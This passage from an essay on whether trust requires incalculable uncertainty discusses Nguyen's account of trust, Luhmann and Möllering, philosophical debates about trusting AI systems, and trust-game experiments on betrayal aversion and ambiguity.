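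Nguyen defines trusting something to do a job as having an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. A climber who trusts her rope is disposed to accept at once that it will hold, and to turn aside questions about whether she should accept this. Nguyen takes this two-layer structure from Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which someone who resolves to run every morning intends both to run and not to reopen the matter when it rains. Nguyen says trust serves a similar purpose, because people have limited attention and have to treat some things as settled in order to think about others. The attitude can still give way, as it would if the climber saw that her rope was badly frayed.

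Nguyen's account of a car crash separates this attitude from any estimate of the odds. Another driver lost control on a country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards he judged the average driver's goodwill and care as he had before, and relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. If his account is right, he lost his trust while his estimate stayed the same. Gambetta's definition does not allow for this, because it equates trust with the estimate. Gambetta could answer that the crash had raised the probability Nguyen really assigned to an accident, whatever he would have said if asked. A bet of Ramsey's kind might settle the question by testing whether he would have paid more for accident insurance after the crash than the week before.

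Nguyen's example of Esi, a memory researcher, bears more directly on the uncertainty requirement. Esi studies how often people misremember, and she accepts that her findings apply to her. She still acts without hesitation on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Nguyen says she trusts her memory, because questioning how well something works in general is different from questioning it on a particular occasion. She could therefore know the error rate of human memory precisely and still trust her own.

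The same seems true of the climber. The standard test shows how much a new rope can take, not how often ropes break in use. Suppose a laboratory supplies that figure, and she learns as she ties in that ropes like hers break in one hard fall in 500,000. She will probably climb exactly as she did last week, with her mind on the next hold, even though the ignorance version implies that she can no longer trust her rope.

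### Whether a rope can betray anyone

A defender of the requirement can deny that the climber trusted the rope. The test used for the bank loan was whether someone would feel wronged or merely unlucky if let down, and a rope cannot wrong anybody. Annette Baier, whose 1986 article started the modern philosophical debate, used a similar test. A lecturer who treats a colleague's daily walk past her door as the signal to leave for class has no complaint on the day he stays at home, unless he had promised to knock. Baier concluded that people can rely on objects but can trust only other people.

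Nguyen accepts betrayal as the sign of trust and argues that objects can betray. People say that their hands or their memory have betrayed them, and he quotes an earthquake survivor who called the ground's betrayal "the ultimate treachery". He thinks this is because people build some things into their own way of acting. When a car's steering fails, the driver reacts much as she would if her arm stopped responding. Nguyen calls this reaction alienation and considers it a kind of betrayal, or at least something very close to it. He doesn't treat moral fault as the main factor, since payroll staff who neglect their duties make him angry but he doesn't feel betrayed by them.

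His own example of a bookshelf is a problem for this view. He says that if the shelf collapsed, he would be deeply annoyed but would not feel betrayed. Yet he presumably never questions whether it will hold, so by his definition he trusts it. Either an unquestioning attitude is not enough for trust, or a sense of betrayal is not a reliable sign of it. He could exclude the shelf by adding to his definition that the thing must be part of how a person acts. Surprise might also explain much of the sense of betrayal, since people are more startled when something they had stopped thinking about fails.

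The rope is therefore a counterexample only for people who accept Nguyen's wider sense of betrayal. But the climber also depends on her belayer, who has undertaken to hold her. Suppose the climbing centre keeps good records, and belayers with his experience drop a partner once in 200,000 falls. She knows the figure and gives him no more thought than she gives the rope. If he lets go of the rope to answer his phone, he has still wronged her, and the figure doesn't excuse him. Her reliance on him is therefore a counterexample even for people who accept only the stricter sense of betrayal.

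### Between knowledge and ignorance

Several sociologists have nevertheless made uncertainty central to trust. In his *Sociology* of 1908, Georg Simmel placed trust between knowledge and ignorance. A person who knew everything about someone would not need to trust him, and a person who knew nothing about him could not reasonably trust him. People who know the odds but not the outcome fall between the two. A lender may know that 2 in 100 borrowers default without knowing whether a particular borrower will. Simmel's account therefore supports the claim that trust requires incalculable uncertainty only if knowing a frequency counts as knowing everything.

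Simmel also thought that trust in people can contain something besides knowledge, which he compared to religious faith. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), he contrasted this with a farmer's belief that his field will bear grain again, which he treated as a weak form of inductive knowledge. A defender of the uncertainty requirement could say that the climber's attitude to her rope is like the farmer's attitude to his field, and reserve the word "trust" for the faith-like element.

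Guido Möllering developed this further element into a theory. In his account, a person interprets what she knows about someone and forms a favourable expectation that her knowledge doesn't fully support. She then suspends her remaining doubt, which means she acts as though things had already turned out well. Möllering calls the uncertainty irreducible, because if evidence could remove it, she would have no doubt to suspend. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) lists him with Gambetta among those who treat trust as rational choice. This fits him badly, because suspending doubt takes a person beyond the reasons she has for a choice.

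Möllering offers the requirement its best support, because he explains why trust seems to involve more than accepting evidence. But people can also suspend a doubt they have measured. Imagine two lenders who both know that 2 in 100 borrowers default and lose the whole sum. One sets aside £4,000 against every loan of £200,000, just as Knight's champagne maker allows for burst bottles. The other lends to a man he knows and plans as though the money were certain to come back. They have the same evidence, but only the second has suspended his doubt. Suspension is therefore compatible with knowing the odds but not with letting them guide the decision, so Möllering's theory fits the uncalculated reliance version better than the other two.

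### Confidence and trust

An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) states the requirement most plainly, saying that people need trust "when you cannot predict behavior and outcomes". They need it with strangers, when neither a system of sanctions nor a shared background makes the other person predictable. Where prediction is possible, the essay speaks of confidence, and its examples include choosing an architect. On this view, the climber has confidence in her rope rather than trust. But a woman who leaves her children with a sister she has known all her life also has confidence rather than trust, if she can predict how her sister will behave. Williamson kept the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers, and the essay comes close to excluding those relationships.

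The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes confidence from trust differently. For him, familiarity is the background people take for granted, and confidence and trust are two ways of expecting something that may not happen. Someone out for a Sunday walk is confident that no car will leave the road and hit him. He does not consider alternatives, and if a car does hit him, he will blame something outside himself. Luhmann uses "trust" for cases like hiring a babysitter, where someone who could have stayed home chooses to take a risk and may regret that choice if it goes badly.

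In Luhmann's scheme, whether the climber has trust or confidence depends on how she sees her situation. She chose to leave the ground and might regret it, which suggests trust, but once on the wall she considers no alternative, which suggests confidence. Luhmann accepts that people can see the same relationship either way, as when a patient goes to a doctor. He also describes trust as exposure to disappointment by other people's actions, so the belayer is a better candidate for it than the rope. He says expressly that his distinction has nothing to do with how probable a disappointment is. A defender who uses his word "confidence" for the rope therefore cannot cite him to support the claim that known odds exclude trust.

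Luhmann comes closer to requiring uncertainty that cannot be calculated when he says that trust is possible only if the potential damage may exceed the advantage sought. Otherwise, he thinks, the decision is merely one of rational calculation. But under Coleman's rule, a loss larger than the gain means that the chance of success must be above one half, and people can calculate such bets as readily as any others. Coleman did so for the Hambros loan, which easily meets Luhmann's condition.

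### Which class this rope belongs to

The defender has another reply. Even if one hard fall in 500,000 breaks a rope, that is a fact about a population of ropes, and the climber wants to know about this rope today. The English logician John Venn discussed the difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. Every single case belongs to many classes, and the failure rate can differ from one to another. Suppose that someone had kept the following records, whose numbers are invented:

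| Class of ropes | Hard falls recorded | Breaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ropes | 2,000,000 | 4 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Ropes kept indoors, away from chemicals | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ropes more than ten years old | 40,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ropes more than ten years old, kept indoors and used on sharp limestone | 30 | 0 | unclear |

A twelve-year-old rope that has hung in a cupboard between trips to a limestone crag belongs to all four classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But the class that fits this rope best has only 30 falls, too few to give a reliable failure rate. Even if one fall in 20 broke such ropes, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing 30 falls without a break. The climber can get a reliable rate only from a broader class, whose ropes are only roughly like hers.

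Nguyen uses an old rope to make a different point, against philosophers such as Sanford Goldberg who think that trust in a product is trust in whoever designed it. Nguyen replies that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope doesn't care about the manufacturer's intentions. She wants to know whether this rope is still sound after everything that has happened to it. The reference class problem makes that question hard to answer with statistics.

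However, using this problem to defend the uncertainty requirement proves too much, because the same doubt arises about one house on an insurer's books or one spin of a particular roulette wheel. If that doubt makes the climber's risk incalculable, then hardly any single risk is calculable, and the contrast between trusting and betting on known odds disappears. Knight saw only a difference of degree between counted cases and estimates, but he did not go that far.

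The problem also matters little for a rope the climber bought last week. Every class she could sensibly put it in has a tiny failure rate, so she doesn't need to choose between them. The banker was in the same position when his whole range of estimates lay above the threshold for lending. The choice of class does matter for an old rope, which careful climbers inspect and eventually throw away. The uncertainty requirement therefore implies that the old rope leaves more room for trust than the new one. A defender can reply that room for trust is not a reason to trust. But she would still have to accept the implausible claim that a climber who never thinks about her new rope does not trust it, while one who has managed to stop worrying about a worn rope does.

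A better defence drops the claim that the odds must be unavailable. The chance that the rope will break can be calculated, at least roughly, but the climber relies on it without working out the odds before each move. This defence abandons the impossibility and ignorance versions and keeps the third, in which the reliance is uncalculated. Nguyen also requires some resistance to reopening the question of whether to rely on something. He says that a walker who is not thinking about the ground on a hill path, but would start checking it at the first bump, neither trusts nor distrusts it.

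Nguyen also allows calculation before trust begins. A climber can decide to trust a rope because it has held her many times, and from then on she stops questioning it. This brings uncalculated reliance closer to Cohen's example of the firm that studies a supplier's record before accepting its promise. The firm calculates when it makes the deal, but in the following weeks it can either take the supplier at its word or keep calculating the odds of delivery.

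### Checking a record and keeping watch

Even if trust means not questioning, we can check up on someone first and still trust them afterwards. Suppose a woman is going abroad for a month and a friend offers to look after her flat and her cat. Before agreeing, she telephones two people he has done this for, and both praise him. She then leaves and thinks no more about it. Her enquiries gave her a reason to trust him. Someone who makes no such enquiries can easily trust the wrong person. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very probably trusted her, and would not have done so if they had known this.

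A camera in the kitchen is different. If the woman watches the pictures every evening because she is afraid her friend will forget to feed the cat, she is relying on him without trusting him to remember. If a neighbour could also go round within ten minutes of a missed meal, she hardly needs to trust him. Not trusting him and not needing to trust him are separate, and either can occur without the other. She might have the neighbour's help and never look at the pictures, in which case she trusts her friend although she could manage without trusting him. She might also watch from a country where she can reach nobody, in which case she doesn't trust him but has no protection if he forgets.

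Andrea Ferrario and his co-authors hold that a doctor trusts a medical AI system when she relies on it without monitoring it. As Zanotti and colleagues describe this view, she first relies on the system while revising her beliefs about how well it performs, and begins to trust it when she stops gathering information and simply relies on it. The novice climber progresses in a similar way. A good record allows the doctor to reach the second stage.

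A person who has stopped monitoring may still notice trouble. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper on trust in AI, describes a disposition to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. The paper calls this disposition epistemic vigilance and holds that it should always accompany trust, but that actively searching for such signs is incompatible with trust. Climbing partners, however, routinely check each other's knots before leaving the ground, even after years of climbing together. This is an active search for faults, but they do it to follow a rule rather than because they have doubts, and they finish before the climb begins.

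In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, which draws on interviews about trust between people, Frederiksen uses the term "risk compartmentalisation" for the ways people contain a risk so that they can go on trusting. The knot check is plausibly one of these, because it deals with the risk in thirty seconds on the ground and the climber can then forget about the risk.

### Trust in machines

Nguyen applies his account to search engines and phones as well as ropes, which puts him at odds with philosophers who think that trust in AI is impossible. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so they cannot be trusted on accounts that require goodwill or obligation. He accepts that they meet the conditions of accounts that treat trust as a rational prediction, but says that such accounts describe reliance. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European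 Commission's expert group on AI ethics, had already dismissed the group's guiding idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues point out that, on this objection, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the concept doesn't apply to them, just as colour doesn't apply to numbers.

Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" without treating machines as people. They propose that trust in AI and trust between persons share a conceptual core but are distinct. They argue that a purely predictive account cannot distinguish a trustworthy system from a merely reliable one. They say the difference lies in the ethical choices and values that go into designing and using the system. This avoids Ryan's objection, since a hospital can consider whether a system treats patients fairly without supposing that the system cares about them. It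 also means a person can be right to withhold trust from a system whose error rate she knows and finds acceptable.

Durán and Pozzi organise the debate around the idea that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. They survey several accounts of trust in AI that either supply this factor or do without it. Some philosophers credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency. Others, following Ferrario, require only reliance without monitoring. Philip Nickel thinks that people trust a system when they give it authority to use discretion, and that its designers have to answer for the result. Margit Sutrop holds that people are really trusting the designers and developers. None of these accounts requires the odds of failure to be unknown. They disagree about what kind of thing can be trustworthy, and a complete record of a system's failures would not resolve that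 disagreement.

Michael Pope (2024), in *The Conditions of Trust*, argues that it is a mistake to search for one extra factor, because trust takes many forms, all of which dispose people to rely on others. In his view, people can trust AI, so the useful question is whether they should. Tallant (2019) takes a similar position on ladders, as the title *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t* indicates. If Pope is right, people can trust both the belayer and the rope, even though only the belayer can break a promise.

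Good performance does not always make trust appropriate. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses a system to predict customers' illnesses and sets their premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified the system. A customer may still be justified in distrusting it, even if its scores are accurate, because the insurer makes more money if they are too high. Knowing the system's error rate would not remove this reason for distrust. The argument is close to Hardin's view that trust depends on whether the other party has reasons to take one's interests into account.

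Paaßen and colleagues also argue that a person can trust and distrust the same system at once. For example, she may trust it with the task its developers trained it for but distrust it with anything else. Nguyen can agree, because he defines trust as trusting something to do a particular job. He has more difficulty describing the insurer's customer, who may accept that her score is accurate and still object to what the insurer does with it. An attitude of not questioning the system's performance does not cover that objection.

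### A dilemma for trustworthy AI

The philosophers Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs use Nguyen's account to argue against making trustworthiness the goal of AI ethics. If trust requires goodwill or mutual regard, trusting an AI system is misplaced, because the system has neither. If trust is an unquestioning attitude, people could trust an AI system, but encouraging them to would be negligent, because somebody has to look out for problems such as the way systems that sort people into categories can reinforce existing prejudices. A third option is to use "trustworthy" to mean "reliable". Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that a count of errors is less informative about a machine learning system than about a human expert, because the system's errors can be so strange.

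The charge of negligence depends on who trusts the system. Someone might accept that an individual user should not ignore an AI system but think that society could reasonably trust it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer by assuming, for simplicity, that if a technology deserves a whole society's trust, it must deserve the trust of at least one person who makes decisions about deploying or regulating it. No such person has the right to ignore how it works or what it does, so society should not trust it either.

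The same reasoning seems to count against trusting ropes. An engineer who sets rope standards must not ignore how ropes fail, yet she can climb on Saturday without thinking about her own rope. Like Esi, she questions how something performs in general but trusts it on particular occasions. If trusting AI is negligent and trusting ropes is not, there must be a relevant difference between them.

Nguyen warns against a kind of gullibility in which people too readily build new technologies into their thinking. A company can change how its search engine ranks results without users noticing, while a rope in a cupboard stays much the same. A rope is also easier to monitor. Wear often shows on the outside, though acid can weaken a rope without leaving a visible mark, and nobody can overlook a break. A classification system's wrong answer may look exactly like a right one, so a user who waits for signs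 of trouble before questioning the system may never see any.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs leave some room for the unquestioning attitude, since most people will never regulate AI and it would be good if they could ignore the regulators most of the time. They regard this as trust in institutions, not in the technology, and compare confusing the two to confusing trust in a prison system with trust in a prisoner. The two kinds of trust are still connected. A climber who trusts the organizations that test ropes has a reason to stop questioning a new rope that has passed. If she is right to trust those organizations, it is partly because their staff continue to question ropes.

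## The trust game, where the odds depend on another person

The belayer's record of one drop in 200,000 falls was an assumption, and people who rely on a stranger seldom have a figure like that. Economists use the trust game to study how such people decide. One player, the truster, can keep a sum of money or pass it to an anonymous partner. The experimenter multiplies whatever she passes, and the partner decides how much to return. In the original version, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995, the truster could send any part of her money. In many later versions, she must keep all of it or send all of it.

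The players usually play together only once, without talking or learning each other's names, so a selfish partner loses nothing by keeping the money. The truster has to guess how many people would behave decently in the partner's place. Unlike the stories of the bank and the rope, the game lets an experimenter control what the truster knows about the odds.

### Attitudes to risk

If trusting is a bet, people who are comfortable with risk should trust more often. *Is trust a risky decision?* (Eckel and Wilson, 2004) compared people's decisions in a trust game with two behavioural measures of their attitude to risk and found no statistical relationship. According to *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004), a questionnaire about those people's taste for excitement was more closely related to their decisions. *Social risk and ambiguity in the trust game* (Fairley, Sanfey and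 colleagues, 2012) lists five studies, including Eckel and Wilson's, that found no clear link between trusting and attitudes to lotteries.

There may still be a weak link between willingness to gamble and sending money in the game. Fetchenhauer and Dunning calculated a correlation of about 0.25 from Laura Schechter's 2007 figures, and their own experiment gave almost the same result. Schechter (2005) had explained why even a weak link matters. A person may send money because she thinks well of her partner or because she doesn't mind gambling, and the game alone cannot separate the two. *Trust Games Measure Trust* notes that, by then, researchers were using such games to support conclusions about economic development and whole cultures.

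Daniel Houser and two co-authors tried to separate the two explanations by replacing the partner with a computer in some versions of the game. They also measured attitudes to risk with a standard test in which people choose between pairs of lotteries as the odds change. According to Fairley and colleagues, the test predicted how much people staked on the computer but not how much they sent to a person. Houser and his co-authors concluded only that nobody had yet found how risk matters to trust, not that risk is irrelevant.

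People may not regard trusting as a bet at all. Or they may regard it as a bet with unknown odds, so that their behaviour in lotteries with known odds is a poor guide to whether they will trust. The second explanation makes ambiguity important to trust, but not part of what trust is.

### The price of betrayal

Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked whether people demand better odds from a person than from an urn. In their trust game, the truster could take $10 each for herself and her partner, or leave the decision to him. He could then give them $15 each, or take $22 and leave her $8. Trusting him could gain her $5 or lose her $2, so by Coleman's rule she should trust him if the odds of him splitting the money equally are better than 2 to 5, a chance of about 28.6%.

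The experimenters asked the truster for the lowest chance of the good outcome at which she would take the risk, rather than for a yes or no. They called this her minimum acceptable probability and compared it with the true chance, which they had not told her. If the true chance was at least as high as her figure, the risky option went ahead. Otherwise, she got the $10. She had no reason to misstate her figure, because it affected only whether she took the risk, not how likely she was to win.

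In the trust game, the true chance of a fair split was the share of partners who had chosen it, which was 9 of 31, or 29%. In the other two conditions, the experimenters settled the outcome by drawing from an urn of 100 marbles, 29 of them white. One of these conditions also paid a passive second person, in case people's thresholds depended on what somebody else would receive.

| Condition | What settles the outcome | Number of decision makers | Mean threshold | Median threshold |
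|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for one person | The urn | 25 | 37% | 30% |
| Lottery that also pays a second person | The urn | 29 | 32% | 29% |
| Trust game | The partner | 31 | 54% | 50% |

To explain the gap, Bohnet and Zeckhauser treated the threshold p as the chance at which the sure payment and the risk are equally attractive. If U(sure), U(good) and U(bad) are the values a person places on the three outcomes, then

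p = [U(sure) − U(bad)] / [U(good) − U(bad)]

For someone who cares only about dollars, the threshold p is (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or 28.6%. If being cheated felt as bad to her as losing another $3.87, the bad outcome would be worth $4.13 and her threshold would rise to 54%. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this additional loss a betrayal cost and the resulting reluctance betrayal aversion. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reported the same reluctance in six countries, including Brazil and Oman.

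The hurt of betrayal is close to the sign of trust used in the earlier cases, which was feeling wronged rather than unlucky. The subjects named the odds at which they would take the risk. If they demanded better odds from a person than from chance because they expected betrayal to hurt, then they expected it to hurt even at odds they knew were acceptable. That would count against the ignorance version of the uncertainty requirement, under which a person trusts only if she has no estimate of the probability that she will be let down.

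### Measuring ambiguity about a partner

A truster in an ordinary trust game is much like someone betting on black in Ellsberg's urn. She knows everything her partner could do but has no evidence that establishes how likely each choice is. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) argue in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* that economists have misinterpreted trust games by ignoring attitudes to this ambiguity. They use a method they had applied to the game a year earlier, in an experiment with 182 people in Rotterdam. They excluded 20 for repeatedly giving inconsistent answers, leaving 162 for the analysis.

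In the 2019 experiment, a truster could take €10 for herself and €10 for her partner, or let him choose between three divisions. He could give them €15 each, keep €18 and leave her €10, or keep €22 and leave her €8. Suppose she thinks the three are equally likely. Trusting him would then earn her €11 on average, more than the sure €10. But if she is averse to ambiguity, she may use Ellsberg's rule and give equal weight to that average and the worst case. This values trusting at 0.5 × €11 + 0.5 × €8, or €9.50, so she takes the €10. An observer might conclude that she has a low opinion of her partner, but someone with the same opinion and no aversion to ambiguity would trust him.

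To separate each truster's opinion of her partner from her attitude to ambiguity, the experimenters offered her side bets. One bet paid €15 if her partner had chosen the even split. The other paid €15 with a stated chance, which began at 50%. The computer raised that chance if she preferred to bet on her partner and lowered it if she preferred the other bet. After four such choices, the experimenters had a good estimate of her matching probability, the chance at which she would find the two bets equally attractive. They did this for each of the partner's three options and for each pair of options. Both bets paid €15 or nothing, so her attitude to ordinary risk affected them equally and cancelled out.

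Her beliefs cancel out too once the answers are averaged. Someone who is neutral about ambiguity has matching probabilities equal to her beliefs. Whatever she believes, her figures for the three single options add up to 100% and average 33.3%. Each option belongs to two of the three pairs, so her figures for the pairs add up to 200% and average 66.7%. Two indices measure how far a person departs from this pattern:

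aversion = 1 − (single average + pair average)

insensitivity = 3 × [1/3 − (pair average − single average)]

Suppose a truster believes that the chances of the three divisions are 28%, 30% and 42%, but dislikes ambiguity enough to take ten percentage points off her figure for every bet. Her figures are then 18%, 20% and 32% for the single divisions and 48%, 60% and 62% for the pairs. The averages are 23.3% and 56.7%, so her aversion is 0.20 and her insensitivity is zero. Another truster doesn't mind ambiguity but finds it hard to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so she treats every bet as close to fifty-fifty.

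| Truster | Single average | Pair average | Aversion | Insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Dislikes ambiguity | 23.3% | 56.7% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Treats most bets as even | 43.3% | 56.7% | 0 | 0.60 |

### Who trusted, and whether it paid

In the 2019 experiment, 54% of the trusters trusted their partner. Those who were more optimistic about their partner trusted more often. Among people with the same beliefs, those more averse to ambiguity trusted less often, and a one-standard-deviation increase in aversion went with a fall of about 8 percentage points in the predicted chance of trusting. The median truster had an aversion of zero, so people in general did not dislike ambiguity about their partners, but differences in aversion help to explain why some people trusted less than others.

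Insensitivity instead weakened the link between beliefs and trusting. For someone with no insensitivity, being one standard deviation more optimistic went with a 26-percentage-point higher chance of trusting. The difference was 22 points at the median level of insensitivity and 15 at the upper quartile. An insensitive person is therefore less likely to act on her opinion of her partner, whether good or bad. These are correlations, because the experimenters measured people's attitudes to ambiguity rather than assigning them.

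The three economists also remark that trusting people lost money on average, as in earlier trust games. Their published figures don't bear this out. Of the partners, 22% chose the even split, 25% left the truster €10 and 53% left her €8. The average return to trusting was therefore

0.22 × €15 + 0.25 × €10 + 0.53 × €8 = €10.04

This is four cents more than the sure payment. They also give slightly different shares, 21%, 27% and 52%, which work out at €10.01. On these figures trusting roughly broke even, though rounding could hide a tiny loss and the trusters may have met worse partners than average. Trusting paid less than the trusters expected, since their average beliefs, after correction for ambiguity attitudes, implied a return of about €10.70.

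The experimenters also asked the standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted, along with two similar questions. People who were more optimistic about their partner gave more trusting answers, while their attitudes to ambiguity made no significant difference. This fits Gambetta's definition of trust as a belief about what someone will do. Under that definition, ambiguity aversion affects whether people act on their trust but not how much they trust. The support is modest, because beliefs and ambiguity attitudes together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

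In an earlier experiment, reported in 2012, Corcos and two co-authors found the opposite, that people who were more averse to ambiguity trusted more. But they measured aversion with bets on Ellsberg urns, and people may feel differently about ambiguity in urns than about ambiguity in other people's behavior. Fairley and colleagues found that an urn measure of ambiguity aversion did not predict trust, though a questionnaire about tolerance of unclear situations did. The evidence that ambiguity aversion discourages trust is therefore strongest where researchers measured aversion to ambiguity about the partner's choices, and it comes mainly from a single experiment.

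### Betrayal or ambiguity

Li and colleagues (2020) apply these ideas to the minimum acceptable probability. Bohnet and her co-authors had argued that ambiguity could not affect it, because a subject only says which odds she would accept, whatever she thinks the true odds are. Li and colleagues reply that this assumes people consider each possible value of the true odds separately. They suspect that most people instead consider their overall chance of getting each payment, which depends on the threshold they name.

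They give an example of a woman who doesn't mind betrayal at all. If she knew the chance of getting a fair partner, she would take the risk whenever it was above 24.5%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly 29% of partners are fair, and otherwise considers every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely. The table compares two thresholds she might name. In each score, the best payment counts as 1, the sure payment as 0.245 and the worst payment as 0. The last column uses a standard model of ambiguity aversion, which here squares the chance of getting at least a given payment.

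| Threshold | Chance of best payment | Chance of sure payment | Chance of worst payment | Score if neutral | Score if averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 38.0% | 12.4% | 49.6% | 0.410 | 0.171 |
| 73% | 12.0% | 86.1% | 1.9% | 0.331 | 0.247 |

Her best answer is 25% if she is neutral about ambiguity. If she is averse to it, she does better to name 73%, which almost guarantees that she avoids the worst payment. With the same aversion, she would name 39% for the lottery that also pays a second person, where she is assumed to know less about the odds. An experimenter who saw 73% and 39% would infer that she strongly dislikes betrayal, even though she has no such dislike.

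The example shows that ambiguity could produce the gap that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found, but it doesn't show that ambiguity was the cause. It assumes that the woman is more pessimistic about people than about the lottery, and that she is strongly averse to ambiguity. With settings closer to those that researchers usually estimate for risky choices, the two thresholds are 40% and 31%, a gap of only 9 points, compared with 22 points between the mean thresholds in the original experiment.

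Li and colleagues then tested directly for betrayal aversion, using the same kind of side bets with 248 students. One group bet on the marking of a hidden card, a second on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and a third on what a partner would do in the trust game. If people dislike the prospect of betrayal, the third group should have shown the most aversion.

| Object of the bets | Number of students | Mean aversion | Mean insensitivity |
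|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden card | 88 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| A partner's choice of snack | 80 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| A partner's choice in the trust game | 80 | −0.05 | 0.28 |

Students were averse to ambiguity only when betting on the card. Their aversion did not differ significantly between the snack and the trust game, so the researchers concluded there was no betrayal aversion. Insensitivity was highest in the trust game. The researchers suggest that people find a partner's choice harder to think about than a card or a snack, though not more unpleasant to bet on. They also suggest that people feel more competent to judge a fellow student than a marked card.

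The side bets may be a poor test of betrayal, though. A student who bets €15 that her partner will be selfish wins when he is, and the aversion index averages bets of this kind with bets on his fairness. Even when she bets on his fairness and loses, he has not taken money she entrusted to him. The index might therefore miss distress that people feel only after making themselves vulnerable. Quercia repeated Bohnet and Zeckhauser's procedure in 2016 with clearer instructions and again found similar results, so the gap in thresholds seems real even if its cause is disputed.

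### Trusters who know the odds

Experiments in which trusters know the odds are the most informative test of whether trust requires ignorance of them. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment, students at Cornell University received $5, which they could keep or give to a partner. If they gave it away, it became $20, and the partner could keep it all or return $10. The experimenters had already collected the partners' decisions and sorted them into groups, so they could truthfully tell 40 trusters that their chance of getting $10 back was 80% and 35 that it was 46%. Each truster also decided whether to bet $5 on a lottery with the same odds and $10 prize.

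| Decision | Took the risk at 46% | Took the risk at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 28.6% | 77.5% |
| Trust game | 54.3% | 70.0% |

Better odds raised the share who bet on the lottery by 49 points, but raised the share who gave money to a partner by only 16 points, which was not statistically significant. When the odds were 46%, giving the money away returned $4.60 on average, less than the $5 a truster could keep, but more than half still gave it. The uncalculated reliance version of the requirement predicts this indifference to the odds, since a person who doesn't consult a probability won't respond when it changes. But with only 75 trusters, the results are also compatible with a true effect of 30 points.

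Fetchenhauer and Dunning explain the pattern differently. They think people dislike showing a particular person that they distrust him, even when he will never know who they are. In another of their experiments, where trusters did not know the odds, over 60% gave the money when they had already been assigned a partner, compared with about 35% when they would get a partner only if they gave it. In a further experiment, 57% of people trusted a partner, but only 28% would bet on a coin toss that paid them and a stranger in the same way, so an interest in the other person's earnings does not seem to explain why people give the money.

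If this explanation is correct, many of these people were being polite rather than trusting. Someone who hands over $5 while expecting to lose it is not even relying on her partner. In an earlier study by the same researchers, about 70% of people gave their money to a partner, although on average they expected fewer than half of partners to return any. So the weak response to odds doesn't show that trust is insensitive to probability, because the game may often measure something other than trust.

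The same explanation might reconcile these results with Bohnet and Zeckhauser's. A person who names a threshold is not responding to a particular partner, so she can avoid the risk of betrayal without snubbing anyone, but a person who must say yes or no to a particular partner can avoid it only by snubbing them. The games also differed in that a distrusted partner received $10 in one and nothing in the other. Fetchenhauer and Dunning cite evidence that this made little difference, but nobody had yet compared the two procedures directly.

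Fairley and colleagues found a much stronger response to known odds. Each of their 92 participants had ten tokens and decided how many to send to a partner, whom the experimenters would pick at random from a group of four. The experimenters tripled what the participant sent, and a fair partner returned half. In one version of the game, participants chose an amount without knowing how many of the four were fair. In the other, they chose an amount for each possible number of fair partners, and the choice for the actual number counted.

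| Fair partners among the four | Chance of a fair partner | Average number of tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.83 |
| 2 | 50% | 3.45 |
| 3 | 75% | 6.28 |
| 4 | 100% | 8.59 |

A fair partner returned 1.5 tokens for each one sent, so sending tokens raised a participant's expected earnings only if the chance of a fair partner was above two thirds. Most of the increase in tokens sent came near that point, as it would if people were calculating. The procedure may have encouraged calculation, because considering five cases together makes the odds hard to ignore. Participants sent an average of 3.36 tokens when they did not know the odds and 3.90 when they did, with each known-odds case weighted by how likely they thought it was. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

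Fairley and colleagues used these choices to estimate each person's attitude to risks that come from other people. That attitude predicted how much the person sent when the odds were unknown, but their attitude to lotteries did not. They conclude that earlier researchers had missed the link between risk and trust because they measured the wrong kind of risk. This is plausible, but the two tasks are almost identical, and someone who simply likes sending tokens would send more in both. About 30% of the participants sent something even when none of the four partners would return anything.

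The last row of the table also shows why the amount sent is a poor measure of trust. People sent the most when all four partners were fair, so nobody could let them down. If sending more tokens meant trusting more, people would have trusted most in a case where they didn't need to trust anyone.

Other experiments varied how much trusters knew. Anthony Evans and Joachim Krueger found in 2017 that stated odds influenced trusters more than ambiguous information about the odds did. In *Trust and trustworthiness under information asymmetry and ambiguity* (2016), Clots-Figueras, Hernán González and Kujal made the return on the money uncertain and told only some investors the distribution it came from. Neither change affected how much people trusted. However, the ambiguity in that study was about the investment, not the partner's honesty.

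### Deciding without odds

Krueger, Evans and colleagues have since come close to stating the uncertainty requirement outright. In *Heuristic Trust* (2025), they hold that trust is a decision under uncertainty, not risk, and cite Knight for the distinction. A truster has to "replace probability with hope", because she cannot calculate the chance that a stranger will repay her. They add that "if all uncertainty were lost, so would trust".

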